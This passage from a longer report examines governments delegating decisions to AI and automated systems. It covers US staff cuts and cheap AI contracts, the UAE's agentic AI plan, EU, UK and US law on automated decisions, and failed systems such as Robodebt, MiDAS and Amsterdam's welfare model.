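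The Home Office also made the effect of the summaries harder to measure by giving them to all caseworkers in April 2026. Researchers have to compare decisions from before and after the change, and the claimants, rules and staff may also have changed between those periods. If the Home Office had started with a randomly chosen half of its offices, a difference in appeal results between the two halves could have shown whether the summaries affected who received asylum.

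## What pushes governments to delegate more?

The Home Office gave AI summaries to all its asylum caseworkers with little evidence of how the summaries affect decisions. Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives that could explain such haste: AI does administrative work more cheaply, rival states are adopting it, and it may give leaders more control than human officials do. Governments' statements and actions since 2024 give some support to each. AI companies added a fourth by offering their products to US agencies for almost nothing.

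### Fewer staff and more AI

By September 2026, the US federal government had 258,108 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Workforce Changes* data page, which still lacked some defence figures. About 141,000 people had accepted a deferred resignation offer, which kept them on full pay for some months if they agreed to leave. GAO (2026) found that the workforce at 22 large agencies fell by more than 11 per cent between December 2024 and January 2026.

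Meanwhile, agencies reported many more uses of AI. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, counts 710 in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, up 69 per cent from 2024. That implies about 2,100 uses in 2024, so the number had roughly tripled before the cuts began, and the cuts can't have started the rise. Clearer reporting instructions explain some of the growth, and the inventories leave out DOGE's uses.

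Staffing losses may have helped to keep delegation going. In August 2025 Gregory Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for lost staff, according to Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025). He wanted AI to do a fairly modest job, gathering the information a person needs to make a decision, which is level one.

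At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because cutbacks had left the department without enough staff and contractors. He wanted AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, to do the work and report back. Will reports that he also wanted strict limits. Agents would have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and would run without a person only if the agency had a very good system for managing risk, had analysed its networks and kept a protected zone within them. The agency would monitor the networks and tools continuously.

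Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, since the person who hands it over remains responsible for what happens.

Rojas was giving his own view, and his remarks don't show that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about farmers or food benefits. The safeguards he listed come from computer security. They could stop an agent from opening files it shouldn't, but they wouldn't reveal that it had wrongly refused a farmer a loan. His remarks are worrying mainly because his reason was that the department could no longer afford to have people check the agents, not that agents had become reliable enough to work unchecked.

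### Did AI cause the cuts?

If agencies cut staff because of AI and then used more AI to cover the shortage, delegation would be reinforcing itself. If the government cut staff for other reasons and used AI to fill the gaps, the growth in delegation had an outside cause.

Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. Agencies reduced their workforces "in response to presidential directives", according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). More than 148,000 civil servants had left by August 2025, when the government launched its own AI platform and agreed the first cheap deals with AI companies. Only about 3 per cent of the permanent employees who left that year were laid off, while about 40 per cent took the resignation offer. Agencies therefore had limited influence over which jobs fell vacant, and can't have matched many of them to what AI could do. Leaders may have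 ordered deeper cuts because they expected AI to help later, but Barbaccia described AI as a remedy for shortages that already existed.

AI could still affect whether agencies refill the jobs. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, reports on an analysis that the personnel office disputes, saying that agencies had not replaced about 85 per cent of those who left through the programme. The two figures are compatible, since 20,600 is about 15 per cent of the 141,000 who left.

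Some of the unfilled jobs involve deciding cases. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) reports that the VA has lost about 2,600 claims examiners, who decide disabled veterans' claims, and hired 19 between January 2025 and August 2026. It usually hires about 1,000 in eight months. The IRS lost 31 per cent of its tax examiners in 2025. Treasury, its parent department, is hiring examiners again, but 821 of the 822 it took on in the first eight months of 2026 were temporary or on fixed terms.

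The VA now has fewer people who know how to decide a claim. If it stopped hiring examiners because software does part of their work, this would be the kind of loop that a ratchet requires, but Haddad's figures aren't enough to establish that. She also reports that the government hired just one food inspector in those eight months, when it would normally hire about 290, and a language model can't inspect a meat plant in person. Something other than AI must have held back that hiring, and it may have done the same at the VA. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing hiring for jobs that AI can partly do with hiring for other jobs in the same agency.

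Staff cuts give agencies more reason to want AI, but they have also made it harder to adopt, because fewer people are left to install it and check its work. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) notes that many AI specialists were still on probation in February 2025, which made them easy to dismiss. It suggests that employees who saw AI as a threat to their jobs may have quietly blocked trials. Agencies advertised 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, compared with 318 in 2024. FedScoop reports that GAO found staff losses threatened the IRS's ability to benefit from AI.

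### The Emirates' plan to be first

The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious target. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the country would be the first to use them on this scale.

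In May the UAE cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It also approved training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, and told each ministry to set up a team under its minister to carry out the plan, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Middle East AI News reports that the government presented four working agents that month and in June gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to build their own. The early phases concentrated on services such as tax auditing and procurement, and a later one extends to policymaking.

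The UAE government has been less clear about what an agent may decide alone. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop with the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" (ANI, 2026, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*). The slogan is hard to reconcile with the April promise of autonomous decisions. According to *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a French summary of a trade news article, the officials began work on rules for classifying tasks, but the government had not yet published any.

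The UAE cabinet approved a full strategy in November. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists its targets, which include halving the time that government operations take, improving the accuracy and quality of output by 90 per cent and running at least 90 per cent of the systems on secure government infrastructure. None of them limits what an agent may decide. The government could therefore reach the 50 per cent target with very little delegation or a great deal, because an agent that fills in a licence renewal for an official to sign could count towards it just as much as one that refuses licences by itself.

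Kulveit and colleagues expect fear of falling behind to push states to adopt AI. The Emirati statements emphasise the prestige of being first, which is a weaker pressure, since a government can give up a race for prestige without becoming poorer or less secure. Ministers and heads of agencies, however, face strong pressure, because the prime minister said he would judge them partly on how fast they adopted the new system. A minister who delayed an AI agent for six months of testing might prevent serious mistakes but would be judged worse on speed.

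Dubai, one of the seven emirates, has started its own programme to assess hundreds of possible uses of agentic AI across 33 public bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). This is weak evidence that governments are copying one another, because Sheikh Mohammed, who announced the federal plan, also rules Dubai. Better evidence would be a foreign government that cited the Emirati target when it set its own, or dropped a safeguard because a rival had none.

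American officials use the language of international competition. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), which announced new policies on federal AI use and purchasing, opens with America's "global dominance" in AI. That argument is mostly about the strength of the country's AI industry, so it gives agencies a reason to buy American AI but does little to explain why a benefits office should let AI decide claims.

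### Using AI to get round officials

The clearest case of leaders using AI to bypass their own staff is at the National Endowment for the Humanities, although DOGE got its way there mainly because the acting chair gave in.

At both the endowment and the VA, a few outsiders ran a general-purpose model on documents or spreadsheets themselves. Leaders may be most likely to use AI for control in this way, because it requires no help from the agency's own technical staff. A system connected to an agency's records, however, may depend on the employees it would bypass to build and maintain it. If Brookings is right that some federal employees quietly blocked AI trials, they still had considerable power to refuse.

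When Rama remarked that Diella has no cousins, he was expressing a more respectable form of the same incentive, to take decisions away from officials who might be corrupt. In the Emirates, the prime minister is using the AI programme to pressure ministers, but he has also promised to train the workforce and involve it fully. Neither government has been shown to use AI to overcome officials who refused an order.

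### ChatGPT for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, agreed a price of $1 per agency for ChatGPT (GSA, 2025). Within a week, the agency announced that Anthropic would offer its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under such deals, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

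Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, warned that the real costs would come later, when the offers expired. An agency might technically be free to leave, but its staff would have built months of work and habits around one product, so the government would have less bargaining power. In August 2026, Google's distributor still said that agencies would have to renew at a per-user price.

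The renewals varied more than that warning suggests. GSA (2026) describes the new terms for ChatGPT, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes those for Claude. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google extended its offer twice. The government's own platform, USAi, which gives agencies access to models from several companies, stopped being free in September, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

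| Product | First offer | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Half price, charged by use, for 27 months from October 2026 |
| Claude | $1 | 40 per cent off, charged by use |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | The same price until 28 February 2027 |
| USAi | Free | A platform fee plus the cost of use |

Charging by use could slow delegation a little. Under a flat price of $1, an agency could run another thousand files through a model at no extra charge. Now each file adds to the bill, and the total is hard to predict because a few heavy users can account for much of it. This gives finance officers a reason to ask what the extra use achieves. But for many tasks the charge will probably be small compared with the cost of an official's time.

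An agency that has lost its staff is in a weaker position to refuse a price rise. The hypothetical agency from earlier spent 10 million a year on caseworkers and looks three years ahead. Suppose the AI system's errors cost 3 million a year, as it expected. By the same formula, going back to caseworkers pays once the system's yearly price A exceeds

S − E + R/T

A supplier without rivals could charge up to about 8.3 million a year if rebuilding the agency's staff costs 4 million, and 11 million if it costs 12 million. The 2.7 million increase would come solely from the agency having become less able to do the work itself. Competition limits this because an agency can often change suppliers instead of rebuilding its staff, and at least three large companies wanted the federal business.

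Officials' habits also make the tools hard to withdraw. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency cancelled its subscription, staff might paste the same documents into a service the agency couldn't monitor.

### What slows adoption

Nearly 60 per cent of federal AI uses with a known status were still in trials or earlier stages in 2025, according to Brookings' study of adoption. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all reported uses. According to FedScoop's *Federal CIO Greg Barbaccia on AI-ready federal talent*, Barbaccia expected the number of reported uses to double, but agencies can list experimental uses long before they rely on them.

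Federal rules cause part of the delay. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available, and a far better model may be on sale by then. A cloud service needs a security authorisation, and a major change to it can require another assessment. Getting permission to survey the public about a tool can take six to nine months. GSA's central deals removed much of the work of purchasing general chatbots, which may be one reason these chatbots spread so widely.

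Old data systems hinder higher levels of delegation more than lower ones. A chatbot can summarise a letter that an official uploads, but a system that decides claims needs reliable access to wage records, medical files and earlier decisions, which agencies often keep in outdated databases that don't connect to each other. The United Arab Emirates has fewer such problems. It already has a national digital identity, and in April its cabinet approved rules for collecting data once and sharing it between public bodies.

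Unions have apparently done less to slow adoption than their opposition to the cuts might suggest. Andrew Huddleston of the American Federation of Government Employees, quoted in an article by the software company Salesforce, said the union had no "blanket opposition" to AI, but he did not expect the Trump administration to use it in ways that would improve services or protect jobs. This is one statement from one union, and it does not show what local branches have negotiated or blocked.

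About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role, up from 37 per cent four years earlier, according to Pew figures cited by Brookings. Only 17 per cent expect it to benefit the country over the next two decades. Brookings concludes that agencies will struggle to win support for using AI in sensitive services. But people can object only to uses they know about. The humanities endowment did not mention ChatGPT in its letters, and the Home Office does not specifically tell asylum claimants that a model summarised their interview. In the 2025 US inventories, the entries for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about how agencies manage their risks.

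## Has the law made it easier to leave decisions to machines?

Since 2023 the European Union, Britain and the United States have all changed their rules on automated decisions, but not all in the same direction. A law permitting such decisions lasts until a legislature repeals it, so it could allow delegation to continue after its original supporters have left, whereas staff cuts and cheap AI contracts can end with the government that arranged them.

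Suppose an AI system recommends refusing Maria's disability claim, and Jonas approves the refusal after one minute without opening her sixty-page file. In most places she could appeal in the ordinary way. Where she lives determines whether she would also learn that the AI system had in effect determined the outcome, or could insist that a person properly review her claim.

### When a score counts as the decision

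Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, if the person has explicitly agreed, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The last exception matters most to governments, because it lets a parliament authorise a benefits system at level four. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as Maria's medical records. Without her explicit consent, the agency would need a law that serves a substantial public interest.

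The word "solely" seems to give agencies an easy way to avoid the rule by having an official approve each result. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

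The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score that plays such "a determining role" is itself an automated decision. If the CJEU had ruled otherwise, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

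In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the CJEU considered real authority, not only the formal right to decide. By the same reasoning, the recommendation to refuse Maria's claim could count as the decision if Jonas's office almost always follows its system. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. Maria would therefore need data on how often officials depart from the recommendations, and agencies seldom publish that data. The CJEU set no threshold for how often an office must follow recommendations before they count as decisions, though accepting 99 in 100 would resemble the banks' practice and accepting 70 probably wouldn't.

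It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies to a single agency. The CJEU was worried about one organisation holding the information while another made the final decision. A benefits office that runs its own system does both, so this concern carries less weight there. But the court's argument about the determining role does not depend on how many organisations are involved.

Article 22 protects only individuals. It would not help a company that lost a tender because of an AI assessment, and it does not apply to a program that marks regulations for repeal.

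### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's newer AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so the classification does not depend on whether a person or the system made the decision. A system is high-risk if public authorities are meant to use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should get and for how long, and then makes a recommendation. Maria's case would fall under the Act no matter how long Jonas spent on it.

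Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that this focus on suppliers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, an on-screen warning would remind an official of the bias but would not give them more time for each file.

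Article 86 of the EU AI Act is more useful to Maria. It gives people harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements, so an agency could not comply by pointing to Jonas's signature.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect and postponed the high-risk rules for benefits systems to 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, so compliance would have cost far more than expected. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the substance of the duties has not changed.

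Systems already in use when the duties take effect have longer to comply. An agency that starts using one in November 2027 has until 2 August 2030, unless somebody significantly changes the system's design before then. This gives agencies a reason to introduce systems before the duties take effect and then leave them unchanged. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a system would count as a significant change. If it does, an agency might keep an outdated model to avoid the duties.

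In the meantime, it is unclear whether the right to an explanation under Article 86 applies. The postponement does not mention that article, which had its own starting date of 2 August 2026, but it covers the rules that define a high-risk system. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so Maria cannot invoke the right.

The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their employees understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Another change could help claimants by letting agencies process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find out whether a system is biased. An agency could then check whether its benefits tool wrongly refuses one ethnic group more often than others.

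### Britain's general permission

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to a permission with safeguards. An agency may now leave a significant decision entirely to a machine if it informs the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

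The old restriction still largely applies to sensitive data. Maria's claim depends on medical evidence, so the agency could automate the decision only if she explicitly consented to all the processing involved, or if a law required or authorised the decision and it served a substantial public interest. The Act makes more difference to decisions that don't use such data, such as those on claims that depend only on income and rent.

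A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This is a better test than whether an official signed the decision, and spending one minute on a sixty-page file would probably not count as meaningful involvement. But the Act doesn't say how much reading is enough. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

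With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that a certain kind of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement. They can add to the four safeguards but can't remove any. Yet they could achieve much the same result by declaring that a quick approval counts as meaningful involvement, because the safeguards would then no longer apply. They could also declare that one-minute approvals don't count, without passing a new act.

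The test is much weaker for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Decisions by a level-three system, whose output stands unless an official objects, would not count as entirely automated even if no official ever looked at them.

According to Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live*, the British government gave up a more sweeping reform because it feared losing the EU's "adequacy" decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to Britain. The European Commission had examined the new rules on automated decisions as part of its adequacy review. EU law also limits how far a British government can loosen its own law, as long as British companies need that data.

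### American rules that a memo can replace

The US has no general federal statute like Article 22. Its main rules for federal agencies are memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In March 2024 OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required minimum precautions for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt them or obtain an extension, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. The memo was still in force in March 2025, when DOGE was using ChatGPT to sort humanities grants and barely checking the answers.

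On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles. The new memo merges the two categories of risk into one, "high-impact" AI, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. It keeps many of the precautions and gives agencies another year to adopt them.

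OMB defines a use of AI as high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on such things as a person's rights, health or access to government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, assessing the risks posed by asylum seekers or allocating care under public insurance. The last category probably includes the systems that Medicare's contractors use in the WISeR pilot.

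For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system in advance, assess its likely effects, have somebody who didn't develop the system review the assessment, monitor the results and train the operators. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency that doesn't meet the requirements must stop using the AI.

Agencies can avoid these requirements in several ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm every year that the waiver is still justified. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. An agency can also conclude that a system isn't high-impact because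 its output is not a principal basis for the decision. In Maria's case, it could say that Jonas decided on the evidence in the file and only consulted the recommendation.

### How far US agencies complied

Assessments of earlier AI directives found that federal agencies had implemented them weakly and inconsistently, according to Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025). After the 2025 memo's first deadline for publishing compliance plans, FedScoop could find only about 20 plans across 22 agencies.

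The precautions were due by 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems in use, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. These agencies apparently withdrew systems because of the rule, although FedScoop could not tell how well they had carried out the precautions they reported.

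Other agencies were behind. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact system, and the State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, had not published updated inventories.

The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy each reclassified some of their own systems as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Those decisions may have been correct, since the systems were a records tool and two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, which are unlikely to decide anyone's claim. An agency that can reclassify a system has little need for a waiver, and FedScoop found that few agencies were using one. The Department of Energy had a waiver for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

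The memo also has gaps. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* reports that the Government Accountability Office found OMB's guidance did not fully address privacy risks. Because the memo is an instruction to agencies, Maria would normally have to rely on another law to challenge the refusal in court.

States can go further by statute. A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to assess an AI system's likely impact before introducing it, and requires the state to keep a public inventory of its systems. The inventory must record whether each system makes decisions independently or only informs them, and agencies must assess both kinds. A new governor could not cancel the law with a memo. But the law regulates systems, not individual decisions, so it would not require an official to spend more than a minute on a person's file.

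### One refusal under five sets of rules

| Rules | Does Jonas's approval take the case outside them? | What the rules offer Maria |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Perhaps not, if his office nearly always follows the system | A ban on the decision unless an exception applies, and a right to have a person intervene |
| EU, AI Act | No | An explanation of the AI's role, once the duties apply |
| Britain, 2025 Act | Only if his minute was meaningful involvement | The restriction on using health data, and the four safeguards |
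| US, 2025 memo | No, if the recommendation was a principal basis for the refusal | Human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Connecticut, 2023 law | No | An assessment of the system before the state uses it |

None of these rules clearly authorizes what Jonas did. Overall, though, the law has become more permissive since 2024. Britain changed the principle itself by statute. The EU kept its duties but postponed them by 16 months, and the new American deadline was also 16 months later than the old one. Agencies can use that time to build systems and cut the staff who used to do the work. However, the CJEU made Article 22 harder to avoid, and the AI Act will impose duties that did not exist before 2024.

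### The case for an open permission

A law that allows fully automated decisions could make agencies more accountable than one that bans them. Under a ban, an agency that wants to automate has a reason to add an official who approves everything. The agency can then claim that a person decided, and the applicant gets neither a careful review nor the protections for people refused by an automated decision. If the law allows automation, the agency can tell applicants openly that it is automating the decision and give them a way to object.

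This could also make better use of officials' time. Suppose Jonas spends one minute approving each of 400 refusals. If the agency dropped those approvals and 10 claimants asked for a person to intervene, he could spend 40 minutes on each of their files. He would be far more likely to notice that Maria's doctors disagree.

The argument depends on people objecting when they are wrongly refused, and those who are ill or don't read the language well may find that hardest. The other 390 refusals would lose their human check, though at one minute each it was a weak one. An agency could partly make up for this by having Jonas also study a random sample of the uncontested refusals.

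A more basic problem is that the British Act leaves in place much of an agency's old incentive to claim that a human was involved. An agency owes the person affected four safeguards if it admits to automating a decision, but none of them if it successfully claims meaningful human involvement, so it may still prefer to have an official approve the system's output. Article 86 of the AI Act largely removes that incentive, because the duty to explain depends on whether the agency used the system's output, regardless of who signed the decision. A general permission to automate would work better with a duty of that kind, but Britain has not adopted one, and people may not be able to use the EU's until the end of 2027.

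## When delegation fails, does the work go back to people?

Even if Maria won her case under one of these laws, the agency could keep the system that refused her. If the agency cancels the system, officials may take the work back, another system may take it over, or the agency may stop doing it. News reports tend to call all three outcomes a cancellation, but only the first returns the decisions to people.

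The best-documented failures are older than language models and involved fixed rules or statistical scores. Enough time has passed to see what replaced them.

### Robodebt in Australia

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people who had supposedly been overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme relied heavily on yearly tax data. It spread a person's income evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

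Suppose Liam earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when he earns nothing. His income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. He now appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, and has to find old payslips to prove he didn't.

Officials had used averaging before, but investigated only about 20,000 mismatches a year. The automated scheme could start that many cases in a week. Between July 2015 and November 2019 it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication.

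Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In February 2017 an official named Taylor, who feared that the head of her department was being misled, emailed the head about "a very dramatic change" in how staff calculated debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The national ombudsman investigated the same year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme also continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The government generally did not appeal these decisions, so each loss affected only one debt and no binding ruling covered the rest.

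A lawsuit finally stopped Robodebt. In November 2019, almost five years after the lawyers' advice, the government conceded in the case of Deanna Amato that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt, according to the news site BTW Media. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted when he received its findings in 2023 (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

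Only some of the work went back to officials. When the policy changed, The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, reported that the government would still use averaging but add "proof points". Since December 2020, employers' payroll reports have supplied many people's actual earnings, so another automated system now does part of the job with better data. Most of the search for debts ended. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, officials would have needed 20 years to investigate 400,000 people.

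### Dutch parents and Michigan's unemployed

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score claims for childcare benefits by their risk of error. An applicant's lack of Dutch nationality could raise the score, and officials examined the claims that scored highest. When officials found a mistake, even a small one, they often demanded the whole allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Fraud teams also pursued groups of parents without using the model, so the model caused only part of the harm.

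The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in August 2017. After more pressure from journalists and members of parliament, the tax authority stopped using the model in 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials had made the decisions to reclaim money all along, so they had none to take back when they lost the tool that picked their cases. They did have new work, because the government had to set up an organisation to examine tens of thousands of compensation claims individually.

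Michigan is the clearest case of decisions going back to people. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with their employers' records. If it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that claimants had stopped checking after they found work. If the claimant didn't reply, the system could find them guilty of fraud, and the agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

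Claimants' lawyers sued in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped using MiDAS to find fraud without staff. Staff took over the fraud findings, and the agency kept the software for other work on unemployment claims. A later state review reversed 85 per cent of about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44 per cent of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, but the second rate is high enough to show that adding people to a process does not fix it if they work from the same bad evidence.

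### Amsterdam stops after a pilot

Amsterdam wanted a model to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate for possible errors or fraud. The city took unusual care, leaving nationality out of the model, consulting outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and testing for bias. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data.

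In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications. The model's earlier bias reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without finding more cases that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it late that year, and caseworkers continued to screen applications.

This was a good reason to stop, even though the city had found signs of bias in the caseworkers' choices too. The caseworkers were no worse than the model at finding problems, and the city hadn't yet given up the old process. An agency that had already moved its caseworkers to other jobs might have read the same results as a reason to adjust the model again.

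### What 61 cancellations have in common

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers, at the Data Justice Lab in Britain, asked experts in these countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites, mostly in 2020. They recorded every factor that contributed to each cancellation, so one system can appear in several rows of the table.

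| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Not all 61 cases involved a government giving up a working system. Eighteen were advance bans or moratoriums, many on police use of facial recognition, and in three more, governments abandoned the system during development. They dropped the other 40 systems later, nine after a test and 31 after putting them into use.

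Redden and colleagues' figures show why agencies stopped using the systems, but not how often officials took over the work. That varies widely among the cases on their list, which include Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's fraud findings, and police forces that stopped using facial recognition. Officers in those forces could go back to identifying suspects in other ways or leave more of them unidentified.

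### Withdrawals of language models since 2024

Governments have also withdrawn language models for less dramatic reasons. Britain retired Redbox because commercial assistants could do the same work. By January 2025, its Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system, including one meant to help staff advise jobseekers. Nevada gave up its plan to use AI for invoices after disappointing results.

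New York City's chatbot for business owners gave illegal advice, for example that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Reporters exposed the errors in March 2024, but the city kept the chatbot online with warnings. In January 2026, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down to save money.

| What happened to the work | Examples |
|---|---|
| It went back to people or stayed with them | Britain's welfare prototypes, Nevada's invoices |
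| Another AI system took it over | Redbox, the US State Department's chatbot |
| It ended | New York's business chatbot, DOGE's sorting of humanities grants |
| Unknown | High-impact systems that the US departments of Veterans Affairs and Labor withdrew or paused in 2026 |

In most cases where people now do the work, they had never stopped doing it. Because of a court ruling, the National Endowment for the Humanities offered to restore its grants, but DOGE had finished sorting them a year earlier. No publicly known withdrawal since 2024 has returned routine decisions about individuals from a language model to officials. Such systems may rarely fail badly, agencies may keep them even when they do, or too few may have been in use long enough to tell.

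The sample can't show which, because cancelled systems make the news and faulty systems that stay in use usually don't. Suppose 100 government systems have serious faults and reporters expose 20 of them. If governments cancel 15 of those 20 and five of the other 80, someone who finds cases through the news would conclude that governments cancel three in four faulty systems, when the true share is one in five. Redden and colleagues relied partly on news reports because few governments kept public registers, so their finding that media coverage often preceded cancellation may partly reflect how they found their cases.

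Some cancellations also go unnoticed, especially those of small pilots that an agency never announced. Researchers could get a better estimate by taking every entry in one year's American inventories and asking each agency a year or two later who or what now does the work. They would need to ask because an entry that disappears may only have changed its name.

### When the US government banned one supplier

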